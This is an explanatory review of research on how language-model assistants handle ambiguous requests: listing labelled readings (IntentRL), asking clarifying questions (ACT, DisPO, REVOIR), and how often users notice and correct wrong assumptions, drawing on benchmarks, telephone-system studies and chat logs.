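All of these results rely on simulated users. M R and colleagues tested their trained image assistant with real people and found that its pictures matched the intended image more closely than the untrained version's. The trained assistant also generated less text overall, about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) per round instead of 5,600. It produced less hidden reasoning but more text for people to read, which a per-word penalty like β would count against it.

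## Can a model be trained to label each answer with the reading behind it?

When a reply gives several answers, the user has to work out which one fits the question they meant. In early work on covering several readings in one reply, users had to find their answer in a paragraph of prose. More recent work trains a model to label each answer with its reading, so that every entry in the list states its assumption.

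### Long answers in prose

In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) had annotators write paragraph-long answers to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They thought a bare list of answers might not satisfy users, who often don't know why their question has more than one. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two answers because a revolution changed the ruler that year, which a list of two names wouldn't explain. The annotators had to explain where the ambiguity came from and how the answers were related. Their answers averaged about 65 words.

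Researchers score a model's paragraph by checking whether a second model can recover each answer from it. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) gives the example "Who directed Scarface?" The second model must extract "Howard Hawks" from the paragraph when the question specifies the 1932 film, and "Brian de Palma" when it specifies the 1983 film. According to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023), a paragraph gets full marks on this measure only if the second model answers every version of the question correctly.

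The user has a harder task than the second model, because nobody gives them a precise question for each reading. They have to read the whole paragraph to learn that there are two films and find the sentence about theirs. Saparina and Lapata give the example of a user who asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia and then "What other state ruled it?" Their sample prose answer dates Greater Moravia to the 9th century, but places the Polish state only at some later time and gives no date for the Holy Roman Empire. For database requests, prose may not work at all, since there may be no natural way to merge two SQL queries into one answer.

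### How IntentRL scores a list

In November 2025, Saparina and Lapata published an alternative training method called IntentRL. (It is unrelated to *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to ask questions before long research tasks.) Their method trains a model to reason about what a request could mean, then write up to five pairs, each with a reading stated in words and the answer for that reading. For a clear question, the model should write only one pair. The training data must include a list of correct answers for each question, but no clarifying questions or descriptions of the readings are needed.

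The scoring program compares every answer in the model's list with every correct answer. For SQL, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same results and 0 if they don't. For text, it is a word-overlap score between 0 and 1. The program then matches the model's answers to the correct ones, one to one, to maximize the total similarity. Because each correct answer can have only one match, repeating an answer doesn't raise the score.

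The reward depends on the kind of question:

- ambiguous question: recall = total similarity ÷ number of correct answers
- clear question: precision = total similarity ÷ number of answers in the list

| Correct answers | The model's list | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Both correct answers | 2/2 = 1 |
| Two | Both correct answers and a spurious one | 2/2 = 1 |
| Two | One correct answer | 1/2 = 0.5 |
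| One | The correct answer | 1/1 = 1 |
| One | The correct answer and a spurious one | 1/2 = 0.5 |

A spurious answer therefore halves the reward if the question is clear but doesn't reduce it if the question is ambiguous, so the model has to estimate which is more likely. Suppose it has two candidate answers and assigns probability q to the question being ambiguous. The average reward is q + (1 − q)/2 for listing both and q/2 + (1 − q) for giving only the better one, so listing both is better when q is above one half.

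The mix of training questions therefore matters. Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous questions until they make up three quarters of the training examples. A model that couldn't tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones would then average 0.875 by listing two answers and 0.625 by giving one. In the original training data for Abg-CoQA, one of their datasets, only 11% of questions are ambiguous, so the same model would average 0.56 by listing two answers and 0.94 by giving one.

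Training on the original mix had the effect expected from this arithmetic. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model finds every correct answer. It was 15.5% instead of 61.0% on Abg-CoQA, and 9.2% instead of 74.1% on Ambrosia, the dataset the film request comes from. Saparina and Lapata explain this differently, saying that clear questions are easier and dominate the training signal. Both effects may contribute. Either way, the developer's choice of mix affects how readily the model lists readings.

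### Results against prompting and imitation

Abg-CoQA contains questions about a short passage, each following one or two earlier turns of conversation. Most of the ambiguity comes from words such as "he" or "it" that could refer to several things. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, separately on each dataset. They compared the results with those of prompted models and of the same small model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate correct outputs. All figures in the table are percentages. Recall and full coverage are for ambiguous questions.

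| Method | Abg-CoQA recall | Abg-CoQA full coverage | Abg-CoQA precision, clear questions | Ambrosia recall | Ambrosia full coverage | Ambrosia precision, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted 4B model | 62.3 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 22.5 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Prompted 235B model | 63.1 | 45.5 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuned 4B model | 48.1 | 20.3 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| IntentRL, 4B model | 78.1 | 61.0 | 40.7 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

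On Abg-CoQA, imitation mostly taught the model to give one answer. On Ambrosia, imitation worked fairly well, but IntentRL found every correct answer for another 15% of questions. Larger models did not match IntentRL either. With the same prompt and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 found every correct answer for only 16.0% of Ambrosia questions.

Sampling repeatedly from an untrained model didn't reveal many of the other readings either. When the 4B model answered each Ambrosia question ten times, with no mention of ambiguity in its prompt, recall rose from 21.2% to 24.2% and full coverage stayed at zero. The model kept returning to the same reading. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore poor evidence that a request has only one reading, and an assistant that relied on it would overestimate p.

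Saparina and Lapata also tested the Ambrosia-trained model on AmbiQT, a dataset introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023). Its ambiguity comes from the database, as when "List the ids of all students" could refer to a column of admission numbers or a column of roll numbers. IntentRL reached 66.9% recall and 49.1% full coverage without training on AmbiQT. Full coverage was 9.1% for the fine-tuned model and 38.2% for the prompted 235B model.

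The transfer suggests that IntentRL learned more than Ambrosia's question patterns, but the two datasets are similar. *ARCS* (2026) criticises both for having at most one ambiguity per question, few templates, and databases that researchers built or altered to create the ambiguity. Good results on AmbiQT are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle requests with several ambiguities. On AmbiQT, IntentRL found at least one correct answer for 84.7% of questions, slightly below the 88.0% for its authors' previous method, from *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025).

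### Whether the labels identify the readings

IntentRL rewards the model only for its answers, so the model could in principle have written anything as the labels. Saparina and Lapata therefore had three annotators judge whether each label was compatible with its answer. They used 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, which gave 80 label-answer pairs for Abg-CoQA and 92 for Ambrosia. On average, the annotators accepted 90.0% of the Abg-CoQA pairs and 91.7% of the Ambrosia pairs.

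The annotators did not judge whether the answers were correct, and nobody tested whether users could find their own reading in the list. A label can be compatible with its answer and still not distinguish it from the next one. Saparina and Lapata's published output for a version of the film request shows how. The model wrote five queries. Two apply the budget to both genres, two apply it only to the thrillers, and the fifth looks for films that belong to both genres. The list includes both correct queries, so it would earn the full reward.

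Yet no label makes clear that the budget applies only to the thrillers, although two of the queries apply it that way. The first is labelled "either horror or thriller and have a budget of 20 million", which describes the other reading. The second's label is about as ambiguous as the request, so an annotator could reasonably call it compatible with either query. Saparina and Lapata note that a program could remove repeated entries by comparing their results. But a user who wanted every horror film still wouldn't know which remaining entry to pick.

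In a more demanding test, researchers would give each participant an intended reading, show them only the labels, and record which label they choose. Saparina and Lapata leave user studies to future work, including studies of whether people prefer labelled lists to clarifying questions.

The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the list. In the model's reasoning about Silesia, the early Polish state is the most direct answer, but the list begins with Greater Moravia. A developer who wanted a single answer under a stated assumption couldn't just take the first pair, because it may not be the most likely one.

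### Listing readings that nobody needs

On clear Abg-CoQA questions, IntentRL's list included the correct answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct. If each list contains the correct answer no more than once, IntentRL probably gave two or three answers to a typical question that needed only one. Although a model trained this way doesn't interrupt users with needless questions, it does give them extra readings to compare.

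The 4B model had this habit even without reinforcement learning. When it was only prompted, its precision was almost the same, at 40.6%, and its lists included the correct answer less often (77.7% of the time). When the same model answered each question without being told to look for other readings, its precision was 67.6%. The habit seems to come from the instruction to look for several readings, and training with a reward dominated by ambiguous questions did little to correct it.

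An outside test suggests that over-listing is also common on Ambrosia's clear questions, even though the 74.7% precision there looks better. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran IntentRL on all 440 test questions. IntentRL wrote five queries every time, and on average three of them returned distinct results. On 336 questions (76.4%), it produced more distinct results than there were correct answers. Since 131 of the 440 questions are ambiguous, this happened on at least 205 of the 309 clear ones. IntentRL produced exactly the right set for 20.2% of questions. Precision can hide this problem if it counts repeated queries separately, because four copies of the right query and one wrong query would score 80%.

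Yin and colleagues compared IntentRL with their own system, AIR, which looks for a second reading more selectively. In AIR, one agent proposes the most likely reading and another tries to find a different one. AIR then runs both queries and drops the second if the results are the same. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than IntentRL's, AIR gave exactly the right set of results on 49.1% of questions and too many on 33.0%. But it found every correct answer on 75.8% of questions, compared with 82.3% for IntentRL, and took about 40 seconds per request.

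AIR also lists too many readings. One test request is for "all horror films" and, separately, thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget clearly applies only to the thrillers, but AIR added a reading that applied it to both.

Saparina and Lapata defend over-listing by arguing that, in safety-critical applications, listing extra plausible readings is better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. Suppose the list always contains the right answer and the user always picks it, so the only drawback is the time it takes to read. With the illustrative figures for the film request, almost any short list is then better than a silent guess if the preferred reading is right 80% of the time. If it is right 99.5% of the time, a silent guess loses the user about six seconds on average, and a list of several labelled answers probably takes longer than that to read. But if an uncorrected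 misreading wastes 600 minutes instead of 30, the average loss at 99.5% is 1.8 minutes, and the list is again worth reading.

The defence therefore holds when a mistake would be serious, as Saparina and Lapata say, but not for ordinary clear questions about a passage. It also rests on comparing listing only with a silent guess. At 80%, a stated assumption loses 1.24 minutes in the same example, so a list does better only if it takes less than about 75 seconds to read. Real lists are also incomplete. IntentRL missed 22% of the correct answers to ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, and a user whose reading is missing might settle for the closest entry.

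Yin and colleagues similarly argue for AIR that a missed ambiguity can produce a wrong answer without warning, while a false alarm adds one extra round of clarification. They are right about the consequences of each error but leave out how often each occurs. In most real use, clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones, so false alarms have far more chances to occur. The burden of a long list also has not been measured directly. *PAQA* (2024) suggests that listing every interpretation in a clarifying question increases users' cognitive load, but does not test this.

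### The comparison with ACT

Saparina and Lapata compared IntentRL with ACT, a method that trains models to ask. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe ACT in *Learning to Clarify* (2024). It starts from conversations that show whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn, and training contrasts a reply that makes the right choice with one that makes the wrong choice. The model also writes its own reply, which becomes the bad example if it makes the wrong choice. If it makes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation to its end, and the whole exchange becomes a good or bad example depending on the final answer.

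On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL scored 83.0 and ACT 75.1 on a measure of how close their answers are in meaning to the correct ones. Saparina and Lapata conclude that listing readings upfront can be more effective than asking over several turns. However, the two systems also differ in base model and training data. ACT's score comes from Zephyr 7B, an older model, after training on 250 conversations. IntentRL started from a newer model and had more than 6,000 training questions. The base model matters a good deal here, since Gemini Ultra scored 77.5 in Chen and colleagues' test with ten examples in its prompt.

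The measure is also a weak test of how models handle ambiguity, because about 88% of the test questions are clear. The average mostly reflects how well each model answers ordinary questions about a passage. If the measure compares each correct answer with the closest entry in IntentRL's list, extra entries don't lower the score.

ACT isn't a strong example of asking on Abg-CoQA. It chose correctly between asking and answering 86.2% of the time, slightly less often than a model that always answered would have. It did much better on PACIFIC, the financial dataset, at 94.8%. The Abg-CoQA result therefore shows that IntentRL gives better answers than this version of ACT, but not that listing is better than asking.

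### Asking and listing with the same model

In an appendix, Saparina and Lapata compare the two strategies using the same trained model and only ambiguous questions. IntentRL first produces its labelled list, which the user doesn't see, and then writes a clarifying question based on it. A 235B Qwen model writes every reply that users might give to the question. IntentRL then gives a final answer for each reply, and the program scores all the answers together.

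| Strategy | Abg-CoQA recall | Abg-CoQA full coverage | Ambrosia recall | Ambrosia full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the labelled list | 78.1% | 61.0% | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| Ask, then answer | 73.1% | 55.3% | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Asking did worse partly because each extra step could introduce an error. The model sometimes asked about the wrong point, the simulated users sometimes missed a plausible reply, and different replies could lead to the same answer. Saparina and Lapata had not trained the model to ask questions, so such training might narrow the gap.

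The labelled readings were useful even when the user didn't see them. When the untrained 4B model asked questions on Ambrosia, its full coverage was 8.4% without a list of readings and 59.5% with IntentRL's list. A model apparently has to work out the possible readings before it can ask a good question about them.

The scores also assume that everyone who sees a list picks the right entry. If all the correct readings are equally likely, recall is roughly the chance that the user's intended answer is among those given. Listing would then lose its advantage if users picked the wrong entry about 6% of the time on Abg-CoQA or 8% on Ambrosia. The annotators rejected 10% of the labels on Abg-CoQA and 8% on Ambrosia, so the margin is small.

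Lists also help users who can't answer an open question, a benefit these scores don't measure. To get the Holy Roman Empire as the answer about Silesia, a user would have to specify the 14th century, and they may not know to do that without having read the passage. Saparina and Lapata suggest combining the two strategies by showing the readings as options and letting users write their own reply if none fits.

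## Does answering first shorten conversations without causing more misreadings?

A model that gives one answer instead of a labelled list relies on the user to object if it chose the wrong reading. Two studies from 2026 include such objections in their tests. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, by Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft, found that answering first kept conversations short but led to 1.6 to 2.9 times as many wrong assumptions as telling the model to ask. The study that introduced REVOIR found a similar trade-off with a much smaller model.

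### A user who always objects

Each of Dutta and colleagues' test conversations has a hidden list of the user's preferences, which is the smallest set of details that leaves only one valid answer. For the film request, the list might contain one item, "the budget applies only to the thrillers". A request about how well senior staff perform could need three: how to measure performance, whether seniority means age, role or joining date, and what cutoff to use.

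The simulated user points out any preference that an answer violates, and reveals a preference if the model asks about it. The conversation ends when an answer satisfies every preference on the list, or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues count three kinds of error:

- **Incorrect assumptions** are preferences that the user has to volunteer because an answer broke them. A list of five films would add one.
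- **Repeated questions** are about something the model has already asked or the user has already said.
- **Irrelevant questions** are about anything that isn't on the list, such as the order of the titles.

An irrelevant question counts for less early in the conversation, when the model has little to go on. Its weight is

1 / I^(1 − r/n)

where I is the number of readings, n is the number of preferences on the list, and r is how many of them the user has revealed or the model has got right. With two readings and one preference, an irrelevant question counts as a half before the model knows the preference and as one afterwards.

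The clean interaction rate is the percentage of conversations with none of these errors. A conversation can include a single well-aimed question and still be clean, so the rate doesn't measure stalling. It is also a poor guide to whether the final answer is right. On Ambrosia, the set of database questions that includes the film request, Phi-4 and GPT-5.4 had similar clean rates (34.81% and 36.04%), but their accuracy was 44.55% and 66.20%.

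### GPT-5.4 with and without an instruction to ask

Without guidance on ambiguity, all four models in the study usually answered in the first turn. Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 that the requests would be ambiguous and that it should clarify every ambiguity before answering and make no assumptions. They also tested DisPO, a prompt with more selective rules. The table shows averages per conversation for AmbigQA, Ambrosia and nvBench 2.0, a set of ambiguous requests for charts.

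| Benchmark and prompt | Turns | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean conversations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no guidance | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.84% | 63.47% |
| AmbigQA, always ask | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.61% | 59.80% |
| AmbigQA, DisPO | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.49% | 64.68% |
| Ambrosia, no guidance | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.04% | 66.20% |
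| Ambrosia, always ask | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.36% | 61.66% |
| Ambrosia, DisPO | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.78% | 68.72% |
| nvBench 2.0, no guidance | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.90% | 69.48% |
| nvBench 2.0, always ask | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.63% | 70.06% |
| nvBench 2.0, DisPO | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.03% | 69.30% |

Counting turns was bound to make answering first look quick. A question followed by an answer takes two turns, and so does a wrong answer followed by a corrected one. If a request has one unclear point, a model that answers first and handles the correction properly never takes more turns than one that asks.

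Asking first took 4.20 turns on AmbigQA instead of about two, mostly because the model asked poor questions. In some conversations, the user explained which sense of "why" they meant, and the model kept dividing that sense into finer ones and asking about each. In others, the model had correctly worked out what the user meant but still asked them to confirm it.

Asking did prevent many misreadings, so its value depends on how many turns each one took to prevent. On AmbigQA, the instruction added 2.30 turns and removed 0.53 incorrect assumptions, or 4.3 turns for each assumption avoided. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

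| Benchmark | Extra turns per incorrect assumption avoided, always ask | Extra turns per incorrect assumption avoided, DisPO |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Ambrosia | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| nvBench 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

These figures already account for the correction turns that asking saved. On AmbigQA, the instruction was therefore worthwhile only if a misreading, apart from the need to correct it, did as much harm as four extra turns of conversation. That seems unlikely for a question about a film's release date but quite possible for a request for a sales chart that someone is about to present.

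The comparison assumes that the user notices every misreading. If real users noticed only 70% of them, answering first on AmbigQA would leave about 24 uncorrected assumptions per 100 conversations, compared with about 8 for asking. The conversations would also get shorter, because a user who misses a mistake doesn't write back, so a short conversation is not evidence that the user got what they wanted.

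The counts also give every misreading the same weight. A chart with swapped axes and a film list missing seven titles each count as one incorrect assumption, although the user would spot the swapped axes at a glance and might never discover the missing titles.

### Why asking helped with charts

The instruction to ask lowered the clean rate on AmbigQA and Ambrosia but raised it by almost ten percentage points on nvBench 2.0. One reason is that answering first did worst on nvBench 2.0. The chart requests there averaged 1.55 hidden preferences, compared with 1.26 for AmbigQA and 1.16 for Ambrosia, so the model had more to get right in its first attempt. It often guessed which column belonged on which axis.

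The other reason is that GPT-5.4 asked better questions about charts, repeating itself only 0.08 times per conversation. Dutta and colleagues explain that the table limits what a chart request could mean, whereas a general-knowledge question can be read in many more ways. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ambrosia's requests are also about tables and asking did the most damage there.

A difference between the prompts may matter too. The chart prompt lists the permitted chart types and the settings for each, and explains how to choose a type when the request contains a hint. This gives the model a short list of things to ask about. The SQL prompt has no such list, and GPT-5.4 asked far more irrelevant questions under that prompt.

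### Every reading counts equally

Dutta and colleagues ran a separate conversation for every reading of every request, which gave 3,649 conversations from 1,142 AmbigQA questions. If a model always gives the same first answer to a question, and that answer fits only one reading, the answer can be right in at most one of that question's conversations. The model's clean rate without asking therefore can't exceed 1,142 ÷ 3,649, or 31.3%.

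GPT-5.4 scored 31.84% on AmbigQA without guidance, slightly above this limit, presumably because it sometimes asked or varied its answer. This low score doesn't show that it guessed badly, since no fixed guess could have done much better. A model that asked one good question each time could have scored 100%.

If 80% of real users who asked a question meant the reading that GPT-5.4 chose, about 80% of those conversations would be clean if the model answered without asking. Asking first would improve much less, because most of its errors were needless questions.

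The result for charts might even reverse. GPT-5.4 scored 19.90% out of a possible 33.2%, which suggests that its first chart matched one of the listed readings for about 60% of requests. If 80% of users had meant that reading, the clean rate would be roughly 48%, well above the 29.63% for asking first. The 80% is hypothetical, but some imbalance of this kind is likely in ordinary use.

### DisPO, a prompt based on the model's mistakes

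For DisPO (dissatisfaction-guided prompt optimisation), Dutta and colleagues randomly selected 100 GPT-5.4 conversations without guidance and 100 with the instruction to ask from each benchmark, 600 in all. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool reviewed each conversation with its error counts, looked for recurring mistakes, and revised the prompt to prevent them. The researchers then repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared in both revised prompts.

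The resulting eight rules tell the model to ask only about real ambiguities, accept each reply as final, follow standard conventions without asking, and put all its questions in one message. GPT-5.4 itself didn't change, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers used the three counts as a training reward.

DisPO had the highest clean rate on all three benchmarks. On AmbigQA and Ambrosia, it beat the next best method by more than seven points. On nvBench 2.0, the chart benchmark, it beat the simple instruction to ask by only 2.4 points, which could be chance because the clean rate typically varied by about 2.8 points between repeated runs of DisPO.

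Two existing methods had smaller effects. In one, the model asks itself whether it needs a follow-up question. In the other, it samples eight possible readings and asks the user a question if the readings vary enough. On AmbigQA, both had slightly lower clean rates than the model with no guidance. The self-questioning method did improve the clean rate on charts, to 26.03%.

With DisPO, GPT-5.4 still mostly answered first. Its incorrect assumptions fell by only 16% to 24%, and conversations grew by about 0.2 turns. On AmbigQA and Ambrosia, DisPO prevented more incorrect assumptions per added turn than the instruction to ask did, but the differences are small, so the ratios in the table are rough.

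It is less clear that DisPO would work as well outside these benchmarks. The prompt tells the model that its requests will be ambiguous, which was true of every request in the benchmarks. Dutta and colleagues didn't measure how many needless questions the prompt would cause on clear requests.

One of the rules also suits the test better than it suits users. Under this rule, the model should ask when a request has both a familiar reading and a less common one, instead of assuming the familiar one. In the test, every reading appears equally often, so the familiar one is usually wrong. But if a user mentioned someone from Boston, the model would ask a question that almost nobody needs.

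### REVOIR with a user who corrects it

REVOIR decides before each reply whether a question or an answer is likely to leave the user better off. As *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes it, the method has four steps:

1. The model proposes up to five readings and scores how well each fits the conversation, which gives it a rough probability for each.
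2. It drafts one answer and five possible questions.
3. For each reading, it imagines how the user would respond to each question and how they would correct the answer, then estimates how good its next answer would be.
4. It subtracts a penalty for messages that exceed a word allowance and chooses the option with the higher value.

The test used 200 ambiguous questions with 380 readings. GPT-4o-mini played the user and could correct the assistant up to five times. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. A separate judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when corrections were possible.

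| Method | Questions | Corrections | Total | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Ordinary prompted agent | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Prompted agent that takes a vote among five attempts | 5.88 | 0.58 | 6.47 | 0.562 |
| Agent fine-tuned to ask | 4.14 | 0.83 | 4.97 | 0.493 |
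| Asking until the readings narrow enough | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 | 0.541 |

REVOIR with the smallest allowance and the ordinary prompted agent gave about equally good answers, but the prompted agent needed about half as many corrections and its user had to send 2.85 more messages overall. That is 4.7 extra messages for each correction avoided, close to the 4.3 extra turns on AmbigQA, the original source of these questions. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since the two agents differ in more than how soon they answer.

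Asking more questions didn't always reduce misreadings. REVOIR asked more than twice as many questions with the largest allowance as with the smallest, but the user corrected it just as often. The method that kept asking until it had narrowed the possible readings needed the most corrections, perhaps because a small model loses track in long conversations.

At six of the seven word allowances, REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections was 12% to 31% lower than its number of questions when the first answer was final. Answers were slightly better in all seven cases.

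Prompted agents using the stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, instead asked very few questions and gave clearly worse answers than REVOIR. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason made it ask even fewer questions.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could reason at more than the minimum level, its direct answers scored higher than those of every interactive method the researchers tried with it. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five versions. The judge didn't penalize length or readings the user didn't want, so giving a list didn't lower the score. Dutta and colleagues leave lists out of their comparison and treat each entry as a separate assumption. Neither study therefore shows whether a list is better than one answer that the user can correct.

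### Stated and silent assumptions

Neither study separates a stated assumption from a silent guess. Dutta and colleagues prompted the model to mention any assumptions clearly on AmbigQA, but to give no explanations on the SQL and chart benchmarks. The conversations without guidance are therefore closer to stated assumptions on AmbigQA and to silent guesses on the other two. Comparing the benchmarks wouldn't isolate the effect of stating assumptions, because the tasks differ too. The simulated user also checks the answer against the hidden list, whatever the model says about its assumptions.

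REVOIR's prompts don't require the model to state which reading it chose, but some answers include it anyway. GPT-5.4-mini answered the question about Santa with Edmund Gwenn and gave the film's year, 1947, which is enough to alert someone who meant the 1994 remake. Claude Haiku 4.5 named the actors from both films. The results average such replies with any that don't state the reading.

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of disclosing the assumption. Researchers would have to show two groups the same answer, but include the sentence "I applied the 20M budget to both genres" for only one group, and then compare how many people in each noticed that the list was wrong.

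Some related work suggests that stating the assumption might help less than hoped. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether or not it was correct, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. A stated assumption is shorter and more specific than an explanation, but it could also make an answer look more carefully considered than it is.

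Asking first can have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied whether an assistant asked questions before replying. People who had answered questions accepted more of its flawed replies. The experiment didn't vary whether the reply stated its assumptions.

The closest work on stating assumptions is in programming. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model write code together with a list of its assumptions about things such as data formats, error handling and security. The paper describes this strategy as largely unexplored for code generation. Writing the list may also change the code, so a comparison with ordinary code would mix that change with the effect of seeing the list. A fairer test would generate the code and the list together, then hide the list from half the programmers.

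## Do users notice a wrong assumption, and does the model recover when corrected?

Hiding the list from half the programmers would show whether reading it helps them catch mistakes. Even if it does, the model still has to act on the correction. Data from telephone systems of the early 2000s show how often people objected to a wrong assumption. Most of the evidence on whether models recover after a correction comes from language models talking to simulated users.

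### Corrections on the telephone

In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) analysed calls to RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Forty-six people, mostly students and staff, each tried up to ten bookings, which gave 449 calls. RoomLine often misrecognised their speech. It had three ways of revealing what it had recognised, and Bohus counted how often callers tried to correct a wrong value in their next turn.

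| How RoomLine revealed the value | Example | Wrong values | Corrected in the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Did you say 10 a.m.?" | 279 | 250 (90%) |
| Implicit confirmation | "Starting at 2 p.m. … until what time?" | 229 | 111 (48%) |
| Mention in passing | "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.", then a question about room size | 457 | 138 (30%) |

Implicit confirmation corresponds to a stated assumption. A mention in passing resembles an answer that reveals the model's interpretation of the request without drawing attention to it, such as a marketing plan that names the wrong restaurants.

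The wording may not explain the whole difference between these rates. RoomLine usually chose how to confirm a value based on its confidence in that value, and chose at random only a fifth of the time, so the three groups contain different errors. If a caller let a wrong value pass, that value may also have come up again in later prompts and been counted more than once.

Callers rarely objected by mistake. They tried to correct only 2 of the 554 right values that RoomLine confirmed implicitly, and the other 111 of their 113 objections were justified. A system should therefore almost always accept an objection.

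### Errors that callers let pass

Callers did not correct about half of the wrong implicit confirmations at first, but many of these errors did no harm. For example, if RoomLine wrongly recorded that a caller wanted a whiteboard, it could still book a suitable room at the right time.

Of the 118 errors that callers didn't correct immediately, they corrected 49 later in the call. All but two of the 49 were critical, meaning the booking would have failed without a correction. Callers never corrected another 14 critical errors. The remaining 55 made no difference to the booking.

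Bohus doesn't report how many of the 111 immediate corrections concerned critical errors. If none did, callers eventually corrected 47 of 61 critical errors (77%). If all did, they corrected 158 of 172 (92%). Both figures are above about 76%, the notice rate below which asking becomes the better choice in the film example. However, a late correction takes more of the user's time because the conversation has already moved on.

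Chatbot users might notice fewer wrong assumptions than these callers did. Bohus gave each caller a picture of the booking they had to make, so they knew the right values. Someone who asks how well senior staff perform may not have decided whether "senior" refers to age or role, and would then have nothing to compare the assumption with. Callers also had to listen to the prompt, whereas a reader can skip the sentence that states the assumption. But text stays on the screen, so a user who becomes suspicious can go back and check.

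### Why implicit confirmations are hard to correct

Krahmer and colleagues measured how much effort users spend correcting a system. Twenty people made six enquiries each to two Dutch train timetable systems. Their replies averaged 3.4 words after a wrong explicit confirmation and 7.1 after a wrong implicit one. The difference is partly because an implicit confirmation also includes a new question to answer. Errors made replies 1.8 words longer after explicit confirmations and 3.9 words longer after implicit ones, compared with replies to correct confirmations of the same kind.

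Callers also objected less directly. Only 15% of their replies to wrong implicit confirmations contained "no" or a similar word, compared with 57% for explicit ones. In three of the 29 cases, the caller said nothing at all.

Krahmer and colleagues found that callers corrected a detail in 92% of their replies to wrong implicit confirmations, far above Bohus's 48%. But they had already excluded cases in which callers accepted a wrong result, so the 92% doesn't measure how often callers notice errors.

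Errors could be harder to fix when users discover them through an implicit confirmation. Shin, Narayanan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, found that callers who discovered errors this way were less likely to get back on track, and took longer, than those who discovered them in other ways, such as when the system rejected what they had said. One possible reason is that when the system rejects an utterance, there is no wrong value to remove.

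Some people notice an error and still don't mention it. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide for speech applications, warns that users may be reluctant to correct the application or unsure how to do so. It recommends implicit confirmation only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm, and explicit confirmation before any action the application can't undo. An invitation such as "If you meant it only for the thrillers, tell me" may not be enough to get a reluctant user to speak up.

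### Corrections in chat logs

Chatbot users often correct the model. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. Users corrected a misunderstanding (for example, "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") or reworded a failed request in 23% of their turns. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels on a small sample.

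The figure was 7% in a comparison dataset where a person played the assistant. That dataset contained different requests, so the model's behaviour may not explain the whole gap. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified something in 6% of theirs.

These figures don't give the share of wrong assumptions that users notice, because the logs show how many times users objected but not how many times the model misread them. A user who wanted JavaScript can easily see that the code is in Python, but one whose film list is missing seven titles may thank the model and leave without noticing, and the log will look like a success.

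Some users object by starting a new conversation. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. These users had presumably noticed a problem, but the first conversation contains no correction for the model to act on. If the new request is as ambiguous as the old one, the model may make the same guess.

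If a model could predict which requests will lead to a correction, it could make its assumption more prominent in those cases. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small Llama model to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of turn the user would take next. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the request alone gives only a weak warning.

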